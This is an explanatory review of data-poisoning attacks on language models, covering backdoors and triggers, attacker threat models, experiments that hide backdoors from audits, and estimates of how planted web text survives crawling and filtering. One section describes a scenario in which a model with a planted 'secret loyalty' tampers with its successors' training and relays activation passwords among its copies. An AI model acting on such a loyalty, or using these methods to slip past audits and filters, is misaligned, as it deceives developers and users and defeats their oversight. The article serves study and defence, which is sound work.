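# Data poisoning attacks on language models: threat models, evaluation and claims of novelty

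## What data poisoning is and where training lets it in

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker writes or alters some of the data used to train a machine-learning model, usually without the developer's knowledge. A *poisoned example* is a training document, or an input-output pair, that the attacker has written or altered. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning by the attacker's control over part of the training data. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are an obvious target because developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from the public web.

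### Why a model learns from planted text

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output), to make the token that did follow more probable. Over a whole corpus, this amounts to minimising the loss −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it).

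Nothing in that procedure depends on who wrote the text or why. A recipe, a forum joke and an attacker's page all go through the same update. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, wrote the situation down as two nested problems. The developer looks for the parameters θ that best fit the clean and the poisoned data together:

θ* = arg min L_train(D_clean ∪ D_poison; θ)

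The attacker chooses only D_poison and wants the resulting θ* to have a low L_adv, a different loss that measures how far the model's behavior on certain inputs is from what the attacker wants. The developer's algorithm works as designed, so there is no bug in it to patch.

One might still expect a few bad examples to drown among millions of good ones. A toy classifier that Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, use as a thought experiment helps to explain why they need not. The classifier decides whether a text is positive by computing

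p(positive) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where xᵢ counts how often phrase i occurs in the text, wᵢ is the weight on that phrase, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability. The gradient that moves wᵢ during training is proportional to xᵢ. A text without the phrase therefore leaves that weight exactly where it was, and if the phrase is rare in the clean data, the poisoned examples have the weight almost to themselves. Real language models are not linear, and the argument carries over only loosely. But Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point to a similar property of large networks, which have enough capacity to memorise outliers without getting noticeably worse at anything else.

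### Who supplies the data at each stage

Developers build a language model in stages, and outsiders can get poisoned data into each stage in a different way. Vassilev and colleagues reproduce a diagram of the pipeline for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most data. This data is raw internet text, which the diagram labels low in quality and large in quantity. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that any member of the public can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit or fill a website with text of their choosing. Nobody reads all of this text before training; *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the datasets as too large for human scrutiny. Collection also goes on for years. Anthropic (2026) reports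 in its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 that it crawled the web from March 2024 to July 2026. The filtering that follows may still remove a planted page.

*Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn a model that continues text into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions paired with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but it is harder to identify who supplies the data. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists collections of existing datasets, text that other language models generate, and examples that people write or select by hand. Outsiders can contribute to some of these sources. Wan and colleagues note that one Google model, FLAN-PaLM, learned from more than a thousand open-source datasets, that academic projects invite anyone to submit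 tasks, and that OpenAI used prompts its users had typed. Companies also buy examples from contractors, and an attacker might become one. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues caution in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than they have studied tampering with the web.

The data for *preference training* are comparisons in which a person, typically a paid rater, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some developers use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. Others train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). A poisoned example can be as simple as a comparison with the worse answer marked as better. Zhao and colleagues survey several such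 attacks, including one in which Rando and Tramèr used poisoned comparisons to give a model a hidden way around its safety training.

*Reinforcement learning* differs from the other training stages because the model produces its own training text. It writes an answer and receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the InstructGPT pipeline, people supplied the prompts and a reward model supplied the scores. An outsider could therefore influence this stage through the prompts or, indirectly, through the comparisons used to train the reward model.

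Outsiders can't easily tell how closely current developers follow that diagram. A California law, AB 2013, has required summaries of training data since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries and found only broad categories: public information, non-public data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. Neither company named any datasets. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is about as general, though it adds that the synthetic data came from other models and that the company removed duplicates and ran classifiers over the data. With synthetic data, another model becomes a data supplier, which the 2022 diagram does not include.

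The stages of training differ most in who can access them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) separates pretraining from later stages, which require access that an ordinary author of web pages lacks. Zhang and colleagues grant that tampering with post-training data is more potent, but think it is less practical because companies curate those datasets heavily and often check them by hand.

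### Backdoors, triggers and target behaviours

Much of the research concerns poisoning whose effect stays hidden until a particular signal appears in the input. In a harmless example, Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They wanted the model to write English as usual but switch to German after a certain cue. The cue is the *trigger*, the switch to German is the *target behaviour*, and the learned link between them is a *backdoor*.

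Next-token training is enough to produce this behavior. Suppose a few documents start in English, contain the cue, and then continue in German. To predict those documents well, the model has to assign high probability to German after the cue. In the rest of the corpus, the cue never occurs and English follows English, so the model still learns to continue English text in English when the cue is absent. The finished model passes ordinary tests because they do not contain the cue.

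Researchers also like language switching because they can measure it in a model fresh from pretraining, whereas a behaviour such as complying with a harmful request often shows only after fine-tuning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) still uses language switching as one of its two kinds of poisoned data. The other is gibberish, which is common in backdoor research.

The vocabulary of backdoor attacks predates language models. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) took the word "backdoor" from computer security, where it means hidden code that lets in anyone with the right password. The paper described the attacker by a target label y, a key k, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of inputs. The attack works if the model assigns y to inputs from Σ(k) with high probability while still performing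 well on all other inputs. The key is now usually called a trigger.

A trigger can be a fixed string or a broader pattern in the text. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) separates concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from "meta" triggers, which are properties of the text like its syntax or subject. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) treats triggers more broadly as conditional patterns, citing published examples that range from single tokens to themes and cues in another language. If the trigger is an odd string, the attacker or an accomplice has to put it into the input, but if it is the name of a politician or a product, any user who mentions it can set it off.

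### Poisoning that needs no trigger

Other attacks change what the model does for everybody. The oldest aim is to make the model perform worse across the board. Zhang and colleagues tested a subtler attack, which they call belief manipulation. Their poisoned documents were dialogues in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. They wrote 50 pairs of each type and held back some of the questions for testing. They wanted the model to give the slanted answer to anyone who asked about the subject, without needing a cue. Li and colleagues describe a related effect in fine-tuning, which they call safety alignment drift, where a model gradually refuses too little or too much across a wide range of requests.

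Defenders can hardly detect a backdoor until the trigger appears in the input, when its effect becomes obvious. A slanted belief is visible without a trigger, but defenders can mistake it for an ordinary error or a bias the model learned from unpoisoned text.

The distinction between a backdoor and a global change in a model's behaviour is less firm than the terms suggest. Li and colleagues classify an attack as a backdoor if the input explicitly controls the abnormal behaviour and the model otherwise stays relatively normal. A preference for one make of printer that shows up only in questions about printers comes close to meeting this definition, with the topic as the trigger, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a global change. Li and colleagues also allow that one attack can both plant a backdoor and change the model's general behaviour.

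### Attacks that bypass the training data

Several other attacks use planted material to make a language model misbehave, and writers sometimes call them poisoning too. They differ in where the material ends up.

*Prompt injection* happens while the model is in use and does not change its parameters. An application puts its own instructions and untrusted text into the same input, and the model may follow instructions contained in the untrusted text. The attacker can be the user or, in the indirect form, someone who has put the instructions in a web page or email that the model reads.

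Planting text in a *retrieval index* works in much the same way. Many applications search a collection of documents for each question and paste the best matches into the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers that draw on it, until the operator deletes the document. With poisoned training data, removing the attacker's page from the web after training does not change the model's behavior.

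*Editing weights* changes the model's parameters directly instead of going through the training data. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that this usually does not require retraining the whole model. The attacker does need access to the model's weights, and the typical victim is someone who downloads the altered version. Fendley and colleagues call an attack model poisoning when the attacker controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model, and data poisoning when the victim does the training.

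Researchers define data poisoning differently. Zhao and colleagues include prompt injection and misleading in-prompt examples in their survey of poisoning, though they acknowledge that the in-prompt examples don't change the model's weights. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that work only through prompts or retrieved content. The narrower definition seems better, if only because it separates attacks that require retraining a model from those that require cleaning up a document store. The same web page can still be used in both kinds of attack, first as training data and months later as a retrieved document. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher that puts the trigger for an existing backdoor on its own pages, so that a system that retrieves them produces only gibberish.

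### Early history

Poisoning predates today's language models. Wallace and colleagues mention crude attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, both of which learned from what users sent them. According to Chen and colleagues, in most early academic work researchers tried to degrade a whole model and assumed that the attacker could supply a large share of its training data, such as 20%.

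Backdoors in deep networks date from 2017 and began with images. Fendley and colleagues credit the first demonstration to Gu and co-workers, whose classifier misread stop signs that carried a digital sticker. In the same year, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor without knowing the model or seeing the other training data. In face-recognition systems trained on about 600,000 images, five poisoned images were enough for a backdoor tied to a single picture, and around 50 for one tied to a pattern, with a success rate above 90%. The trigger could also be a physical object, and one version responded to a particular pair of reading glasses but not to other pairs.

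Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to text classifiers, and to small language and translation models. They added 50 poisoned examples to the 67,439 used to train a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier then labelled negative sentences as positive whenever they contained a chosen phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also built poisoned examples that never mentioned the phrase, so a developer searching for it would find nothing. These succeeded less often, 49% of the time for one of the phrases.

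Instruction tuning lets models handle tasks they never saw in training, so an attacker could now hope to affect tasks beyond the poisoned ones. Wan and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and poisoned five of them, using at most 400 poisoned examples. On thirteen other tasks, models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misclassified nearly all the negative texts that contained the trigger.

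Researchers studied the poisoning of pretraining last, largely because of the cost of training a model from scratch for every condition they wanted to compare. Zhang and colleagues were the first to do it, in 2024, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text. They then fine-tuned the models as chatbots to see which effects of the poison remained. Work in 2026 has turned to the stages before and after pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* follows planted text from the web page through crawling and filtering, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether poison from pretraining can make a deployed agent carry out an action.

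## Threat models: what the attacker is assumed to control

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and about what the defender can see and do. Researchers need one to run a poisoning experiment, even if they never write it down, because they have to decide which examples to alter, how many, and who then trains the model. For example, an experiment in which the researcher rewrites a tenth of a fine-tuning dataset is informative about a dishonest dataset supplier, but much less informative about someone who can only post on Reddit.

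### The parts of a threat model

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, recorded 34 traits of each, and sorted the attacker's choices into four specifications.

The *poison set* is the part of the data that the attacker alters. An attacker might select it by keyword, taking every document that contains a certain name, or by meaning, taking every document about politics. The *trigger function* T then changes the input of each selected example, and a companion function L changes the answer that goes with it. Together they turn a clean example (x, y) into a poisoned one:

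P(x, y) = (T(x), L(y))

The notation comes from work on classifiers, where every input has a label. A web page has no label, so an attacker who targets pretraining writes both the input text and the text the model learns to predict from it.

Fendley and colleagues call the target behaviour the *poison behaviour*. It may be a fixed output, such as a particular label, or a property of the output, such as containing an insult. The last specification, *deployment*, covers whether the attacker supplies data or a finished model, and whether anyone has to put a trigger into the input once the model is in use. If T leaves the input unchanged, the attacker has corrupted only the answers, and no one has to add a trigger later. An attacker can also use a trigger during training and none afterwards.

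Almost all published attacks insert or replace text. Fendley and colleagues think deletion deserves more study. A member of the public can't delete other people's documents from a corpus, but an employee or the compiler of a dataset can.

A threat model has to state the attacker's limits as well as what the attacker does. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers by their knowledge, capabilities and goals, a division common in security research. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the poison on a replica. This assumption is easy to make without noticing, but an outsider who targets a closed commercial model has no such replica.

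The attacker's budget is the number of examples they can place, which is limited by their money and time. Grosse and colleagues expect attackers to act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. Attackers also need to avoid detection. Researchers have used "stealthiness" to describe both poisoned text that is hard to spot and attacks that alter only a small share of the data. These are separate constraints, since a defender might notice a single document because its wording is odd, or a thousand well-written ones because there are so many.

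Defenders also differ in what they can inspect. A model's developer can, at least in principle, inspect the training data, while a company that downloads the finished model has only the weights and outputs. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that a backdoor rarely shows in the outputs.

### Five attackers

The table compares five typical attackers, roughly in order of increasing control. Real attackers may fall between them.

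| Attacker | Controls | Knows about the training | Limit on quantity | Has to hide from | Defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public writing on the web | The wording of some pages | Roughly how developers collect web text | Pages that crawlers pick up and filters keep | Site moderators and data filters | The collected text, though there is too much to read |
| Hired annotator | The prompts, answers or ratings they submit | The instructions for the job | Their share of the work | Quality checks and other annotators | Each submission |
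| Supplier of datasets or checkpoints | A whole dataset, or a model's weights | Little about what the customer does next | Almost none within their own product | The customer's screening and tests | The product, but seldom how the supplier made it |
| Insider at the developer | Possibly data, code and weights | Often a great deal, including filters and audits | Access controls | Colleagues, logs and audits | Whatever the company records |
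| Malicious model builder | Everything | Everything | None | Users and outside auditors | The finished model |

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, measured how much an attacker gains from more access. Their target was a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. They fine-tuned one to give marks from 1 to 5, and trained a second model, representing the attacker's model, to include the trigger in everything it wrote. If the backdoor worked, the judge would give that second model top marks however bad its answers were.

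The researchers defined three levels of access by whether the attacker chooses the inputs, the labels (here, the marks) and which data to poison. *Minimal access* represents a web author, who chooses only the inputs. A web author can write a very good answer that contains the trigger and expect it to earn a high mark, so the researchers added the trigger only to answers that already had top marks. *Partial access* represents a malicious annotator, who also controls the labels. In the process behind one well-known preference dataset, the same person wrote the instruction and rated the two answers. The researchers added the trigger to randomly chosen examples and raised their marks. *Full access* represents someone who supplies the weights and can also choose which examples to poison. Here the researchers chose answers with lower marks, so that only the trigger could explain the new top mark.

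With minimal access, the attacker's score rose by 20%. With full access it went from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The main experiments used a poison rate of 10%, which someone writing web pages is unlikely to achieve. Tong and colleagues also assumed that the supplier of weights could choose any training data but do nothing else, whereas a real supplier could also change the training procedure or edit the weights. The experiment may therefore overstate the web author's power and understate the supplier's.

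### Suppliers of datasets and checkpoints

Developers who can't afford pretraining usually fine-tune someone else's *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights), often on datasets they also found online. The suppliers of these checkpoints and datasets have become a bigger concern with coding agents, which read and change a project's files and run commands on a computer. A backdoored agent can act by itself, whereas a backdoored chatbot produces bad text that a person may or may not act on.

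In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft described attacks through these suppliers in *Trained to betray*. They warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints used in post-training can lead a coding agent to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's machine. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a longer route to similar harm, starting from pretraining data.

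*Malice in Agentland* (2025) divides the agent supply chain more finely. Developers train agents on traces, which are records of an agent working through a task. An attacker may slip poisoned traces into the fine-tuning data, or release a base model that already contains the backdoor. An attacker who can do neither may still be able to tamper with the environment in which the developer records the traces. A developer can screen traces before training on them, and the paper tests whether standard screening catches the poisoned ones at a realistic false-alarm rate. With a backdoored base model, there are no poisoned traces to screen, so the developer can only hope that fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor.

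An attacker who controls the training procedure can also repair side effects that might reveal a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies fine-tuned versions of open models that volunteers share on public hubs. Fine-tuning on poisoned data planted a backdoor in coding agents but made them worse at ordinary programming, which a customer might notice. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. An attacker who could only contribute poisoned data could not have added this second stage. *Kerkoporta* interprets the need for two stages as a sign that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but predicts that the difficulty will shrink as tools improve.

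A checkpoint supplier may not need poisoned data to backdoor a model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a backdoored one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. It also reports that frontier AI agents can find such edits by looking for anomalies in the weights. This can help customers who download a model, but not those who use it only through a company's website or programming interface, because they never see the weights.

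### Builders who poison their own model

Most research on backdoors treats the model's builder as the victim. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the builder is the attacker and the model's users are the victims. The builder fine-tunes an existing model to promote a slanted view of a politician or company, then shares the model on a platform such as Hugging Face.

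Their main argument is that a malicious builder can poison more of the training data than an outsider can. Earlier studies mostly kept the poison rate at 5% or lower, which makes sense for an outsider, because a large amount of poison might alert whoever is training the model. A builder has nobody to alert and can poison a large part of the data, or all of it. A defence tested only at low poison rates may therefore fail against a malicious builder.

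Here the attacker needs to hide the backdoor in the finished model rather than the poisoning in the data. Das and colleagues assume a suspicious victim who doesn't know the trigger, but checks the model's score on the MMLU benchmark and runs a backdoor-removal method as a precaution. They give the attacker four goals. The model should reliably show the target behaviour when the trigger is present, it should score well on MMLU, and the backdoor should withstand removal. If removal does work, it should at least noticeably reduce the model's general ability.

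In more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues compared triggers made of particular words with triggers that depend on the meaning of the input. Both could produce the target behaviour without much loss of general ability. Triggers based on meaning were usually better at producing negative bias, but neither type was very effective at producing positive bias. So even an attacker with complete control of the training had difficulty producing some behaviours. The two defences they tried reduced the backdoors, but with either a substantial loss of ability or a lot of extra computation.

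### Insiders, states and secret loyalties

An employee of an AI company may have access to data that no outsider can reach, and may know how the company filters and audits it. A foreign state that hacks into the company could gain similar access and knowledge. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers the worst that such attackers might do. Forethought calls it a rough research note, and its argument is based on scenarios rather than experiments.

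The attacker in these scenarios plants a *secret loyalty*, which makes the model pursue the interests of a particular person or group while seeming to serve its developer and users. If the developer came to rely on AI for nearly all of its AI research, the disloyal model could tamper with the training of its successors to give them the same loyalty. Eventually every advanced system the developer produces would share it, and together these systems could help the attacker seize power.

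That version needs no trigger, because the model pursues the hidden goal all the time. In a variant, the loyalty stays dormant until a password appears in the input. An insider adds the password to the company's code or to the model's standing instructions, and the copies of the model that see it pass it on to the copies they work with. Forethought also considers a password that only switches off the model's safeguards. The insider would then use the fully obedient model to plant a loyalty in later models. Forethought finds this threat much less worrying than the other two, but says it may be much harder to defend against.

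This threat depends most on the automation of AI research. Without it, a disloyal model cannot corrupt its successors, and the damage stays closer to that of an ordinary backdoor. In January 2026, Forethought expected these attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matched human experts at AI research and development. It also thought that testers who could see only a model's outputs would probably detect a secret loyalty in the models of that time.

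The note is more specific than most papers about what the defender can do. It sets out three situations:

- **Plan A:** the company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and makes sure that nobody can swap a widely used model for another.
- **Plan B:** the company audits the model and prevents swaps, but has no such record of the data.
- **Plan C:** the company only audits the model. Forethought suspected that this was the position of frontier companies.

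Under Plan C, data poisoning is probably not the easiest method, because the insider could fine-tune a separate copy to be disloyal and swap it for the model that passed the audit. Poisoning becomes attractive only when the company has prevented such a swap. The number of poisoned examples matters less for an insider than for a web author, and knowledge of the defences matters more. An attacker who can test poisoned data against the company's own filter can keep revising it, so Forethought suggests that companies might restrict who knows how the filter works.

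States may also want something simpler than secret loyalties. Banerjee, writing for a newsletter on compute policy, lists these alongside basic backdoors and systematic ideological bias, such as a slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee cautions that the shortage of known sabotage operations is weak evidence of how likely such attacks are, because victims prefer not to publicise them and attackers have no reason to.

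### One success rate under two threat models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2025) sets out three threat models and tests them with the same procedure. In *malicious fine-tuning*, the attacker is a customer who uploads examples to a developer's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training, and who must get the file past the service's moderation system. *Imperfect data curation* involves no attacker. A company wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles, but the articles it collects lean to one side on some issues. In *intentional data contamination*, an outsider knows roughly how developers scrape the web and posts harmful material where they are likely to collect it.

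Bowen and colleagues used a different dataset for each threat model. For the customer, they mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. For the careless company, they mixed similar passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. For the outsider, they used programming tasks in which the code was secure if the prompt stated one year and vulnerable if it stated the following year. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0 to 2% (at most 100) were poisoned.

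They then fine-tuned models on these sets. This is very nearly what the customer would do in a real attack. It is much less like an attack by the outsider, whose pages would normally enter during pretraining, among trillions of other words and before any post-training.

An invented result shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has trained on 5,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and afterwards writes vulnerable code for 90 of 100 test prompts that contain the trigger. Its attack success rate is 90%. (The real results were weaker. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested did not learn this backdoor, and one learned it to a moderate degree at the 2% rate.)

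If the attacker is a supplier who sold the developer that file, 90% is a fair estimate of what the attack would achieve, as long as the developer neither screens the file nor trains the model much further. If the attacker is a web author, 90% is only the last term of a product:

expected success ≈ P(enough pages enter the training data) × P(the backdoor survives post-training) × 0.9

With a one in ten chance of entering the corpus and an even chance of surviving, the attack's overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 4.5%. The first two probabilities are also made up, but a researcher who tests only the last step in effect sets both to 1. Even the 0.9 may not carry over to a much larger corpus. A hundred examples in 5,000 is a poison rate of 2%, and 2% of a trillion-token corpus is 20 billion tokens, far more than one person could plant. The web author has a better chance if the number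 of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

### Whether real attackers have this access

He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, think that researchers too readily assume attackers can reach training data. They sorted published attacks by the access each required and found that, at every stage from pretraining onwards, most assume the attacker can add or change training data. They call this assumption "often unjustified" because developers seldom disclose their datasets and they clean the data they collect. For its Llama models, for example, Meta filtered web text for safety and quality, using fixed rules and other models. Companies also supervise the production of post-training data and check it. He and colleagues add that an attacker who poisons one stage usually has no control over later stages.

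The best reply starts from examples that He and colleagues themselves give. Nicholas Carlini and co-workers had already shown weaknesses in how web-scale datasets are assembled, including their reliance on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker could also become one of the workers who label preference data. Keeping a dataset private does not shut out web authors, who can contribute to it without seeing it. Filters that remove unsafe or badly written text do not establish who wrote the rest.

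This reply works better for pretraining data than for post-training data, which is more closely checked, and it shows only that access is possible, not how likely a given attacker is to get it. He and colleagues are asking researchers to demonstrate how the poison gets into the data as well as what it does there, not to stop their work, and that request seems reasonable.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was publicly accessible. A backdoor attacker usually also needs a way to put the trigger into the model's input, and only 4.7% of respondents reported that outsiders could access both the training data and the model's input.

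The survey also suggests that researchers have assumed attackers can alter more of the training data than is realistic. In an earlier review, mainly of image-recognition research, the attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few survey respondents got that share of their data from public sources; they tended to use a lot of public data or none. Grosse and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on attacks that alter less than 10%. Work on language models has already partly moved that way. Bowen and colleagues, for example, poisoned at most 2% of the data in their experiments.

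These figures may not apply to language models. The survey covered all kinds of AI, and more than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features, which is typical of much smaller systems, so probably few were pretraining a model on web data. The question about access also concerned the final training data, which an attacker may be able to tamper with earlier, at the source. Among respondents whose data was closed to outsiders, about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, although 47.1% used no public data.

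Almost half of the respondents, 48.1%, said that they fine-tune models from third parties. This figure weakens the reassuring reading more than any other, because a malicious supplier of checkpoints could reach those companies without touching their data.

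## Whether planted text reaches the training corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained that researchers take access to training data for granted, as He et al. did two years later. The 2023 paper examined whether an outsider with little money could get malicious data into a large dataset, and described two ways of doing it, one for images and one for Wikipedia.

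Some image datasets consist only of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images from the original sites. If a site's domain name lapses, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They bought some lapsed domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack by looking for sites where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

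The Wikipedia attack matters more for language models. Wikipedia's articles reach training datasets through snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, published on a schedule. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do so keeps the vandalised version permanently. From 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a malicious edit would be in time for the snapshot but too late to be reverted first in 6.5% of English articles, "absent any other defensive measures". For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

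They edited nothing themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures. As a remedy, they proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying the reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimated that waiting one day would catch 90% of vandalism, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%.

The effect of poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia depends on how much of the corpus Wikipedia makes up. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Poisoning 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would affect about 0.004% of the corpus. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from general web crawls. Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy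 for these, because the web as a whole has no moderators and no trusted version to compare a page with.

### From web page to training document

The first step is *crawling*, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases roughly 2 billion pages a month. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away or block them. Common Crawl saves only the code that a website first sends and does not run the scripts in it, so it misses any text that a page loads by script. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes an example. The archive held many pages from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge, but those the lab checked contained no article text.

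The next step is *text extraction*, in which software strips out menus, advertisements and code, ideally leaving the main text. *Language filtering* then removes documents that don't appear to be in the wanted language. *Quality filtering* usually combines fixed rules, which reject documents that are very short or repetitive, for example, with a classifier, a small model that scores how useful the text looks. *Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies.

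Developers differ in the order of their processing steps and in how thoroughly they carry them out. The popular English corpus FineWeb, for example, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus several times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and found that deduplicating across the whole collection would leave 58 million.

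Most crawled pages are filtered out before they reach a training corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, rebuilt the pipelines behind three public text corpora and ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through each. The C4 pipeline kept 15.3% of them, FineWeb's kept 8.7%, and DCLM-baseline's, the strictest, kept 0.2%. Much of this loss was due to language rather than quality, since only 28.1% of the raw sample was in English.

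None of these steps checks whether a text is true or who wrote it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also compared the poisoned examples from three published attacks with clean versions of the same documents, and found that survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. A planted page therefore has a high risk of removal, but largely the same risk as any other page of its kind.

### An estimate for comment sections

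An attacker does not need to own a website to put text on one. Victoria Graf and four co-authors of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* considered text that an outsider posts in the comment section of somebody else's page. They wrote the chance that it ends up in a training corpus as a product of three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

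Whether planted text reaches the training corpus depends on the chance that a crawled page accepts text from outsiders, the chance that this text is still there after crawling and extraction, and the chance that the document then passes the filters.

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two they simulated the attack, because posting on live sites could have harmed people. In the archived copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that still contained one, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which makes 5.5% for all three. Multiplying the factors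 gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about one crawled page in 740. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, without explaining the difference.)

Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is fair only for an attacker who comments on every eligible page in the crawl. For a smaller attack, they calculate that placing 250 documents, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor, would take about 190,000 attempts at a success rate of 0.13%. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

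The first factor is probably too high, because it counts pages that have comments whether or not a stranger can add one. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the same proportion held for the 3.4%, and nothing changed at the later stages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%, which is below Wikipedia's share. A determined attacker could register accounts, but sites may also have protections against automated posting that don't show in an archived page, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation also left out moderators, since the comments it replaced had already survived any moderation.

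The filtering estimate seems more reliable, although it comes from only the Dolma 3 pipeline. With their original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived filtering, not much more than the 5.5% that survived with planted comments. The small difference makes sense because the filters accept or reject whole documents, and a planted comment is usually a small part of one. For the same reason, a page counted as poisoned may contain just two sentences of poison in a long article about something else, and only a training experiment can show what effect those sentences have.

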